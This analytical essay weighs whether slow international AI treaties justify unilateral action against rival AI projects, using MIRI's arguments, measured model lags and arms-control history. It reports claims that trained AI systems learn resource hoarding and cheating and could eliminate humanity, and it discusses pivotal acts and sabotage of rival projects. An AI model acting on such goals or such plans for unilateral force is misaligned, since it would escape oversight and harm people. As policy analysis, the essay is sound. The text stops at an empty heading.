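# Is international governance too slow to replace unilateral action against the spread of dangerous AI?

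## What does the argument say, and what do its terms mean?

International AI governance is the effort by states to set common limits on how companies and governments develop artificial intelligence. Its tools are treaties, controls on the chips that AI systems run on, and national laws that several countries coordinate. Some researchers expect very powerful AI to threaten human survival, and a few of them doubt that these tools can work in time. They reason that once one developer can build a dangerous system, others will be able to do so before any treaty takes effect, so the first developer or state to get there will have to stop the rest by itself. This could mean hacking, sabotage or air strikes against projects whose owners never agreed to any limits.

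### Why some people expect a catastrophe

The fear is about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at almost every intellectual task, which nobody has built. Much of the argument took shape at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *The Problem* (2024) gives MIRI researchers' reasons for expecting catastrophe. They think AI can advance well beyond human ability. In the board game Go, AI systems went within about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best, and transistors already switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. They also think a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals of its own, and the wrong ones, because nobody yet knows how to align such a system, which means making it reliably pursue what its makers intend.

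Nate Soares, MIRI's president, described the mechanism to the Brazilian magazine Exame (*Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes*, 2026). He said that training an AI system on hundreds of millions of hard problems teaches it whatever habits help to solve them, including hoarding resources and cheating. In his account, the system could get rid of people without hating them, simply because it wanted the same resources and was better at getting them.

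Estimates of the danger vary widely. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has at different times given a 10% chance of human extinction within 20 years and a risk above 50%. Soares puts extinction within a decade above 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026), while Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, sees "zero chance". These are personal judgements, and nobody has a good way of checking them. The case for acting alone requires the risk from a carelessly built system to be large enough to justify attacking other people's projects. That is a demanding condition, even though it doesn't require the highest estimate to be right.

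### Diffusion, the window and the tools of governance

Diffusion here means the spread of the ability to build dangerous AI from the first developer to other companies and states. (Economists use the word differently, for the adoption of AI by businesses.) The ability spreads partly because researchers publish their methods and partly because better algorithms and hardware keep reducing the resources needed to train a dangerous system, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its own draft treaty points out.

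The window is the time between the first developer reaching a dangerous capability and others reaching it. Governance time is the time from a serious proposal for a rule to the day the rule constrains behaviour. That day can come well after states sign a treaty, and even after the treaty enters into force, meaning it becomes legally binding, because a treaty doesn't constrain anyone until states have the means to apply it.

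Treaties, compute controls and regulation serve different purposes. A treaty is meant to solve a coordination problem. No state gains from an AI that escapes its makers' control, but none wants to fall behind its rivals, so each needs assurance that the others have stopped development too. The parties get this assurance through verification, the methods they use to check on each other.

Compute controls apply to the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. Software is hard for governments to monitor, but only a few companies supply the chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Regulation binds companies within one country and reaches foreign rivals only if their governments pass similar rules, so people worried about the spread of dangerous AI want governments to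 coordinate.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put as tightly as its defenders could wish, the argument runs like this:

1. Others will catch up. Within a short window, several companies or states will be able to build what the first developer can build.
2. At least one of them will be careless, and one careless project is enough for a catastrophe.
3. Governance time exceeds the window, so no treaty, chip control or coordinated law will restrain the careless project before it acts.
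4. Unilateral action fits inside the window. Unilateral action is action by one developer or one state, without the consent of those affected, to stop or delay others' AI programmes.
5. Therefore the first developer or state capable of acting must act alone.

The claim about carelessness has force because risks add up across projects. Suppose, for illustration, that five projects each have an independent one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If each project's chance is one in twenty, the total is still about 23%. Real projects copy each other's methods and share blind spots, so their risks are probably correlated, which would lower the total somewhat. Even so, making the leading project very safe does not reduce the risk from the other four.

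The premise about carelessness fails if the leader's AI can defend everyone. A 2023 post, *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, lists this as one of three ways to avoid catastrophe, along with lasting regulation and forcibly shutting down rivals, though its writer thinks attack will probably beat defence. A commenter disagreed, arguing that aligned AI with a head start could expand its industry and security forces so far that any dangerous latecomer would face hopeless odds, even after catching up technologically. If the commenter is right, there is no need for a strike against rivals.

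### Yudkowsky's version, in which a developer acts

MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the developer's version of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do roughly the full range of things a human mind can do. Yudkowsky begins by arguing that because graphics processors (GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI) are everywhere and algorithms keep improving in public, five other actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can. Elsewhere in the essay he gives the interval as six months, a year, or "six months or three years". He derives none of these figures, so they are best read as rough magnitudes.

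He then argues that building a weak, harmless system is not enough, because it would not stop Facebook AI Research (his stock example of a careless rival) from building something lethal six months later. Developers therefore have to carry out a pivotal act "while the number of actors with AGI is few or one". A pivotal act is a single action, taken with the help of very powerful AI, that removes the danger from all competing AI projects for a long time. His stand-in is "burn all GPUs", which he says he does not advocate but uses to show roughly how much power is required. He expects the real candidates to stay outside what people can politely discuss. He also denies that there is any weak pivotal act, meaning one that a system too weak to be dangerous could carry out, because a system able to do something that drastic could also kill everybody if its makers aligned it badly.

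Yudkowsky's essay is often behind this argument, but he mainly worries that dangerous AI would spread to weaker and weaker actors over the years, which has little to do with the speed of governance. He writes that if all the powerful actors refrained in unison, this would delay the deadline but not remove it, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped across the whole Earth. He does grant that joint restraint would provide more time, which slow negotiations need.

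The essay also does not call for some laboratory to go ahead. Yudkowsky thinks alignment has to work on the first critical try, within the time limit, and that the field is not on course to manage it. His "must" describes a requirement that he expects nobody to meet. A developer's unilateral time (the time from getting the capability to the day rivals have actually stopped) therefore includes the months or years it takes to align the system as well as the days it takes to use it.

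### The version in which a state acts

A state doesn't need superintelligence to interfere with a foreign AI programme, because it already has hackers, customs officers and bombers. MIRI expects that governments that understand the danger may attack other countries' projects pre-emptively, and presents its treaty as a better alternative. The 2023 post on regulation describes a pivotal act by a state as an extreme and illegal way of implementing AI regulation.

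Unilateral action by a state avoids the hardest part of Yudkowsky's pivotal act, which is aligning an AI first. A government can also act before the dangerous system exists, or against a rival that is ahead in AI. But the target can retaliate, and a raid on a data centre only delays a programme, because the owner can rebuild, whereas Yudkowsky's pivotal act was supposed to end the problem for a long time.

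The terms also overlap. When one government bans the sale of advanced chips to another country, it acts without the consent of those affected, so the ban is unilateral action. Such bans are also a standard instrument of AI governance. Unilateral action therefore ranges from export licensing to missile strikes, and showing that a ministry can write an export rule quickly would not show whether a laboratory can safely disable the world's chips.

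Some current proposals mix pressure with consent in the same way. Andrea Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, written for the nonprofit ControlAI, calls for a US ban and a policy by the US and its allies to "prevent and deter" superintelligence anywhere. That policy should start with bilateral agreements.

### Why slow governance does not settle the matter

Call the window W, the time governance needs G, and the time unilateral action needs U. According to the argument, U is shorter than W, and W is shorter than G. People who find it persuasive tend to focus on the second claim, that treaties are too slow, and they can draw on the record of diplomacy for evidence. But if G is longer than W, it follows only that governance will be late if it starts when the window opens and nothing slows the rivals down in the meantime, which doesn't yet establish what anyone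 should do.

The conclusion follows only if unilateral action is itself fast enough. If the window is 12 months and aligning a system for a pivotal act takes 40, acting alone fails just as a 30-month treaty does. Unilateral action must also be better than the alternatives, including doing nothing. A strike that starts a war, or a pivotal act botched by a misaligned system, could be worse than the danger it was meant to remove. Critics add that even planning a pivotal act frightens rivals into racing, which means cutting time or safety work to reach a capability first. Finally, unilateral action must be the only way to lengthen the window, because if something else can lengthen it, the treaty may arrive in time.

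The clocks do not have to start together, either. The window opens when the first developer reaches the dangerous capability, but governance time runs from the proposal, which can come years earlier. A treaty that takes 30 months, proposed 24 months ahead of the first dangerous system, needs a window of only 6. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published MIRI's draft treaty for a technology that does not exist yet. Whether a think tank's draft counts as a serious proposal is debatable, and a stricter reader would start the clock when governments put a text on the table. In general the agreement is in time if

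G ≤ H + W + E

where H is the head start between the proposal and the opening of the window, and E is the number of months by which other measures delay the rivals.

### An illustrative example

The following numbers are invented to show the argument's structure. The window is 12 months, a full agreement takes 30, and negotiation begins when the window opens, so H is zero. If the rivals are left alone, they arrive at month 12, and the agreement comes 18 months too late, at month 30.

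An interim measure is a quick, limited step that governments take while they negotiate a fuller agreement, such as a moratorium on the largest training runs or an export rule. If they agree on one at month 3 and it sets the rivals back by 20 months, the window becomes 32 months and the full agreement arrives 2 months before it closes. Small changes to these figures would make the agreement too late.

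| Case | Rivals arrive (month) | Agreement constrains (month) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interim measure | 12 | 30 | 18 months late |
| Interim measure adds 20 months | 32 | 30 | 2 months to spare |
| Interim measure adds only 15 months | 27 | 30 | 3 months late |
| It adds 20 months, but negotiating it holds up the full agreement by 4 | 32 | 34 | 2 months late |

The break-even point is 18 months of added delay. An 18-month moratorium would probably add less than that, because researchers could keep improving algorithms while large training runs are paused, and rivals would restart ahead of where they stopped. The interim measure must also be in place before month 12.

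So the premise about governance time has to be much stronger than "treaties take years". It has to be that no measure capable of lengthening the window can take effect before the window closes. There is a decent case for this, because quick measures tend to be weak, and the careless project that everybody is worried about is the one most likely to ignore a hasty moratorium. But the claim is about measures such as moratoria, hotlines and export rules, and the years that diplomats spend on full treaties are poor evidence for it.

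### Who holds the argument now

MIRI, which developed the idea of a pivotal act, now campaigns for an internationally agreed halt. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) described what it considered the most likely route to a good future. A project with a technological lead would build an AGI with the bare minimum of capabilities, align it, and use it to develop a technology that ends the "acute risk period", the years in which AGI carries a serious chance of catastrophe. Humanity could then take its time over everything else. The lead had to be long enough to allow substantial safety work, and MIRI believed no existing project met its conditions.

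The post left open who the developer would be, from a small startup to a multinational collaboration. MIRI was not planning to build the system itself. Some readers thought it was, so *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explained that the list described the least surprising path to a good outcome.

The phrase "pivotal act" spread later. In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the writer recalls hearing people discuss it only from 2020, and much more after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. The writer thinks most people picked up the meaning from context. The original definition, an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, mentions neither force nor acting alone.

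By 2024 MIRI had changed its mind and had more hope for international agreements than for a technical solution. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that its staff had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" about agreements between governments to stop frontier development for a very long time. MIRI made communication and policy its top priority. That December MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research. A year later MIRI (2025) wrote that its mainly technical phase had ended around 2022 and that stopping the race "will require international coordination".

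MIRI kept the premises about diffusion and carelessness throughout. The reasons it gave in 2024 mostly concern how long unilateral action would take. A pivotal act requires a powerful system that its makers have aligned, and MIRI stopped expecting anyone to have one soon enough, so governance could seem the better option even if it was slow. MIRI has not entirely rejected force, since the draft treaty would still permit targeted attacks, as a last resort, on a project that defies it.

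Few people openly defend the full argument today. The 2023 post on regulation described the pivotal act as "thoroughly out of fashion" and said that none of the leading laboratories, think tanks or governments were talking about it. People still use the argument's opening premises to support a milder conclusion, that a developer should keep building because others will build anyway. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned in September 2026, described companies in this position. According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, even developers who fear the technology are afraid to slow down because a rival company or country might get ahead.

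Soares accepts that there are not decades to negotiate, but he told Exame that international agreements tend to come quickly in moments of crisis. He also said that a deal between just the United States and China would be enough to keep any company or third country from acting on its own.

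## How long is the window before others catch up?

No developer has built a superintelligence, so nobody can measure how long others would take to build one. Researchers can measure how far followers trail the leaders with today's AI models, and in 2026 most of their results fall between three and eight months. That is decent evidence that others catch up quickly, but the lag between today's models may differ from the time others would need to match a superintelligence.

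### Lag, catch-up time and window

The lag is how many months ago the leader was at the follower's present level. Catch-up time is how many months the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model as good as one that an American company released six months earlier. The lag is six months, but the Chinese company would probably need longer than that to match the American company's current model, because some of its progress came from copying what the leader had already worked out. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, and eventually it has to do the research itself, which is slower.

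Catch-up time can therefore be much longer than the lag. In an example from Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Neither number is a measurement; Gan took both from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In Gan's model, both numbers can be true only if the follower gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from the leader.

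The window is the lag at the future point when somebody first reaches a dangerous capability. Its length depends partly on what the leader does next. If the leader keeps improving its system and selling access to it, followers keep getting help, and the window should be about as long as the lag at that time. If the leader stops there and keeps the system secret, the window should be closer to the catch-up time. A developer preparing a pivotal act would presumably be secretive, so the window in Yudkowsky's version of the argument is probably somewhat longer than the measured lags imply.

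### What the measurements show

Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which developers keep private and sell access to. This is a rough substitute for comparing China with the United States, because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models and American companies make the strongest closed ones.

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published an estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. They compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated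 them on many random resamplings of the test results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them.

The average lag was four months. The 5% rule favors the follower, and when the open model had to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months. The gap in ability was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

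Rules like this matter a lot because companies release models in steps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the lag comes out too short if you match the follower to the next leading model above it, and too long if you match it to the one below. For example, Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (about 153, November 2025). The lag is more than eight months counting from GPT-5 but five counting from Gemini 3 Pro. scaling01 prefers to fit a trend line to the leaders and another to the followers and compare the two, though this can hide a sudden change of pace.

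In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of the lag in hacking ability, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI gave two Chinese open-weight models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill. It also had them try to carry out whole attacks by themselves on simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI measured the lag as the time between the release of a closed model and that of a Chinese model with similar results. In the United States, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested one of the same two models on an overall measure of capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a commercial index and counted the lag from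 the first closed model to score at least as high as the open model.

| Chinese model | Measured by | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | yaroslavvb | General index | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Simulated network attack | More than 7 |
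| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall capability | About 8 |

The estimated lag for a single model can roughly double depending on the test. AISI found a longer lag on long attacks, which are closer to what a dangerous system would have to do, but it treats those results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests. It's also unclear whether the models got stuck because they were bad at hacking or because they were bad at long tasks in general. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag seems to have shrunk, at least on hacking.

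Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, then made the gap look much smaller. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind, but K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which is building the visible part of websites. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who wrote that China had caught up.

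I don't think the government tests support this. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 performed significantly below the newest leading models on hacking. The blogger thezvi put it at least four months behind overall in *On Kimi K3*, and guessed six.

American companies are much closer to each other. Between 5 February and 5 March 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a model that scores between 155 and 157 on Epoch AI's index, and the differences are well within the margin of error. If one of these companies built something dangerous, another American company might do the same a few weeks later. That makes the window shorter than the Chinese figures suggest, but the US government could restrain these nearest rivals without a treaty.

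### Where benchmark lags may mislead

The measured lag may understate the real one. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and that closed companies don't always release their most capable models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by people who run their own benchmark, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that factor to Epoch AI's four-month estimate would give a lag of nearly eight months.

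Tests can also underestimate a model's ability. The same post warns that private testers of Chinese models often use outside hosting companies, which may run the models badly. AISI did not try to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

A bigger problem is that danger may depend on one skill, while an index averages many. K3 was ahead of the American models at building web pages and well behind at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test about assembling IKEA furniture, so the four-month average doesn't apply to every skill. If followers happen to be good at the dangerous skill, there might be hardly any window. I'd guess they're more likely to be behind on it, because they have done worst on the hardest tasks so far, but the evidence for this is mostly about hacking.

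Progress also comes in jumps. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest increases in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The Chinese models AISI tested matched systems from before that jump, and AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump. Reaching superintelligence might take several such jumps, and followers may not take the same few months to match each one.

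Finally, a month may not always represent the same amount of progress. thezvi writes that K3 is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now". Progress speeds up much more sharply in Gan's illustrative scenario, where AI takes 18 months to go from automating coding to beating the best human experts at everything, and half of that progress happens in the last three months. A follower only three months behind would be halfway there when the leader finished. This wouldn't give anyone more time to negotiate, but it could give the leader a large advantage over its rivals while the window lasted.

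### What lengthens the lag and what shortens it

Copying is the main thing that shortens the window. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and an essay in Lawfare recounts how OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Followers also learn by watching which approaches work. For example, in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says that others built coding agents because everyone could see that Anthropic was investing in them and that they worked.

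Kokotajlo also assumes that Chinese intelligence services have penetrated all the American AI companies and are getting their secrets. He offers no evidence, and says there is little transparency about it.

Followers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. thezvi thinks K3 is somewhat distilled. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 is weak at hacking. One possible reason is that a follower can only copy what the leader's public model will do, and companies try to stop their models from helping with attacks. If so, distillation would shorten the lag on everyday skills more than on dangerous ones.

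A shortage of chips lengthens the lag. Anthropic argues that American policy on access to compute will affect how fast China catches up, though it competes with Chinese companies and would benefit from tighter controls. It is hard to tell from the models themselves how much chips matter. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about one eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, which was less than six months old at the time. The two models have similar scores. Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, but even if it is several times too high, a follower seems to need much less compute than the first company to reach the same level. A chip shortage would probably delay followers by less than the difference in hardware suggests.

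Better security and keeping the best models private also lengthen the lag, because they leave less to steal or distil. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies down would hinder Chinese companies too, since they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Kokotajlo suggests requiring American companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers. He guesses that this would slow them by 25% or 50%, and that China would catch up only a little, though he says these ideas are off the top of his head. If followers depend heavily on copying, the leader could delay them peacefully by slowing itself down.

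AI that speeds up AI research could lengthen or shorten the lag. The leader has the best AI to do research with, so it could pull away, especially if it keeps that AI to itself. But Lawfare's essay argues that when a leader accelerates, competitors often catch up faster, because the leader's work gives them more to copy. Current lags don't settle this, since they come from a period when people still directed most of the research.

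### The time before anyone gets there

Everything so far concerns the months between the leader and the followers, which people often confuse with the years before anyone reaches a dangerous capability. Governments can use both periods, and forecasters disagree much more about the length of the second.

Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expects AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong forecasting record, expects it in 2047, both assuming it arrives before 2100.

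Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. The institute's panel was forecasting AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a system could automate AI research while still being a poor lawyer. But that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference of about 20 years. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so I would give the early dates more weight than the panel does. Neither forecast is for a system that could kill everyone, which might arrive some time after AI automates research.

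For some lesser dangers, the window is less than a year. AISI calls open-weight models' lag in hacking ability a "preparation time" for defenders, and that period began when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026. If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, open-weight models would match those two between August and November 2026. A developer can't take back an open-weight model after releasing it, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards.

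Even Kokotajlo's early date for automated AI research, the end of 2028, leaves governments some time. That date is about 27 months after October 2026, so followers six months behind would arrive in month 33. If governments proposed a treaty in October 2026 and it took 30 months, it would be in place three months before the followers arrived. It would be nine months late if governments proposed it a year later, and 24 months late if they waited for the first developer to automate AI research. On the panel's dates, they could start in the 2030s and still have plenty of time.

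These margins are thin under the early forecast, and because that forecast is a median, there is an even chance that the first arrival comes sooner. If Kokotajlo's date is a year too late, the same treaty would come nine months after the followers catch up, even with an immediate start. For the treaty to arrive in time, the window would have to be 15 months long, which is longer than any of the measured lags and the 12-month catch-up time in Gan's example.

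## How quickly have arms-control treaties been made?

A treaty proposed now that took 30 months might just take effect before dangerous AI arrives, if the early forecasts are right. Arms-control treaties have rarely been that quick. Of the nine agreements in the table below, only the Ottawa convention on landmines went from a serious proposal to a working rule in under 30 months, and the median was nine and a half years. But governments have also settled important matters within days, usually after years of talks that seemed hopeless, so the median is a poor guide to how fast they could act in a hurry.

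### Nine agreements and their dates

Governance time runs from a serious proposal to the first real constraint, and treaty texts give neither date. In the table, a serious proposal is one that a government put to other governments, and talks start with the negotiations that led to the final text. The first real constraint is the month when a party first had to give something up or let inspectors in. Eight of the agreements concern weapons. The table also includes the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, for comparison.

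| Agreement | First serious proposal | Talks begin | Signature | In force | First real constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban (nuclear tests only underground) | April 1954 | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | October 1963 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (no new nuclear states) | October 1958 | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | February 1972 |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty (US and Soviet long-range missiles and missile defences) | January 1964 | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | October 1972 |
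| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | None on the Soviet Union |
| INF Treaty (US and Soviet medium-range missiles) | December 1979 | October 1980 | December 1987 | June 1988 | July 1988 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1972 | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | June 1997 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban (no nuclear tests at all) | April 1954 | January 1994 | September 1996 | Never | None in law |
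| Ottawa convention (landmines) | October 1996 | February 1997 | December 1997 | March 1999 | March 1999 |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone-destroying chemicals) | April 1983 | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | July 1989 |

Several of these entries are judgement calls. The count for both test bans starts with an appeal by India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, as does a United Nations paper on the subject. But the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, an official history, dates the first efforts to negotiate from a Soviet proposal of May 1955. The count for the Non-Proliferation Treaty starts with a resolution that Ireland introduced at the UN in 1958, which *Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, by Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, describes as the origin of the treaty. The treaty entered into force in 1970, but its first inspection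 agreement, with Finland, came two years later. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining, so the treaty hardly constrained the party that mattered most.

The medians below treat the two agreements without a real constraint as slower than all the others.

| From | To | Median |
|---|---|---|
| First serious proposal | First real constraint | 9 years 6 months |
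| Start of talks | First real constraint | 6 years 6 months |
| Start of talks | Signature | 2 years 9 months |
| Signature | Entry into force | 1 year 4 months |

At the first of these medians, a treaty that governments proposed in October 2026 would not constrain anyone until April 2036. If followers are six months behind, Kokotajlo's forecast puts their arrival in mid-2029. Counting the test ban from May 1955 would shorten the median by only nine months.

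How long a single treaty took can depend heavily on the starting date. The Partial Test Ban took effect nine and a half years after Nehru's 1954 appeal, just under five years after the Geneva conference on testing opened, and four months after President Kennedy announced talks in Moscow in June 1963. A prediction of how quickly an AI treaty could be made therefore depends on whether the world is now in a position more like 1954 or June 1963.

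### The hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive, and Washington needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one of them. American diplomats proposed a direct link in December, Soviet diplomats accepted in April, and the two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963. The hotline began working on 30 August, ten months after the crisis, even though it limited no weapons, needed no inspections and did not require Senate approval.

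Diplomats had been working for years on the test ban that followed, though it looks much quicker. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll yielded about 15 megatons, almost twice what was predicted, and the fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Within weeks Nehru proposed a "standstill" in testing. According to a declassified *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956), a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission had already suggested a moratorium on large tests that February. By June the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, was recommending against a moratorium. President Eisenhower was interested in a ban, but according to the National Security Archive, the Commission's chairman and senior Pentagon officials thought that testing kept the country ahead.

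After that the two sides argued mainly about inspections. The Western powers feared that the Soviet Union would test secretly underground, where an explosion can look like an earthquake, and wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet Union would accept at most three inspections a year, while the United States insisted on at least seven. By the summer of 1961, Time reported, the negotiators in Geneva had met 318 times over 31 months without making progress.

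In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union reached a nuclear test ban by leaving out underground tests, the part they could not agree on. Kennedy announced the Moscow talks on 10 June. On 2 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side trusted its own instruments to detect a violation. He had rejected the same idea a year earlier. The talks opened on 15 July, and American, British and Soviet negotiators initialled a treaty ten days later. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October.

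Reaching agreement this quickly meant allowing underground tests, which both superpowers continued. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive. France and China, which wanted to keep testing, never signed.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The nuclear powers had already stopped testing once, without a treaty. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced an end to its tests and invited the others to follow. The United States and Britain kept testing through the summer while experts from eight countries met in Geneva to design a monitoring system, which would have needed some 170 to 180 land stations and ten ships. The two governments then offered to stop for a year once formal negotiations began. The Soviet Union carried out a last series of tests, and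 after 3 November 1958 none of the three countries tested for almost three years.

The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is the best historical example of an interim measure. It took about eight months to arrange and lasted 34 months. It rested on public statements that didn't quite match, and the United States declared at the end of 1959 that it no longer felt bound, though it did not resume testing while the moratorium lasted. France, which had made no commitment, tested its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

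The Soviet Union ended the moratorium with two days' notice, announcing on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing and doing so on 1 September. Its new series included the most powerful bomb ever exploded, at about 50 megatons, so its weapons designers had clearly kept working during the pause. The pause gave diplomats 34 extra months, but they failed to finish a treaty. An interim measure helps only if the negotiators can agree on the rest, and they were no closer to settling the dispute over inspections in 1961 than in 1958.

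### Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States blamed the Syrian government and prepared to strike. On 9 September the US Secretary of State, John Kerry, told a reporter that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons. Russia, Assad's ally, took up the suggestion the same day. Kerry and the Russian foreign minister agreed on a framework in Geneva on 14 September, 24 days after the sarin attack.

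Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October. Within a month Syria had put its declared production equipment out of use, and by June 2014 ships had carried away the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. This is by far the fastest disarmament in the record, but Syria agreed to it under threat of bombing, so the case falls somewhere between a treaty and unilateral action.

Syria's chemical disarmament could also move quickly because the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Syria joined, had already been in force for 16 years, and its inspectorate had staff, laboratories and procedures. The speed had a drawback here too, because Syria had not declared its whole chemical weapons programme. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the inspectorate held the government responsible.

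### The Montreal Protocol

Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Nordic governments proposed international limits in 1983, but the Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments only to research and further talks.

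Two months later three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Negotiations on binding limits began in December 1986 and took nine months. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the protocol in September 1987. From July 1989 the industrial countries had to freeze their use of CFCs at 1986 levels, then halve it over the next decade. The signatures came 28 months after the *Nature* paper, and the freeze came 50 months after it.

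The ozone hole probably helped by alarming the public, but scientists had not yet established its cause when governments signed, and the negotiators relied mostly on older forecasts of worldwide ozone loss. It also helped that the American company DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986, and that chemists already knew of plausible substitutes. The first limits were modest, and governments tightened them from 1990 onwards.

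### The Baruch Plan and the Comprehensive Test Ban

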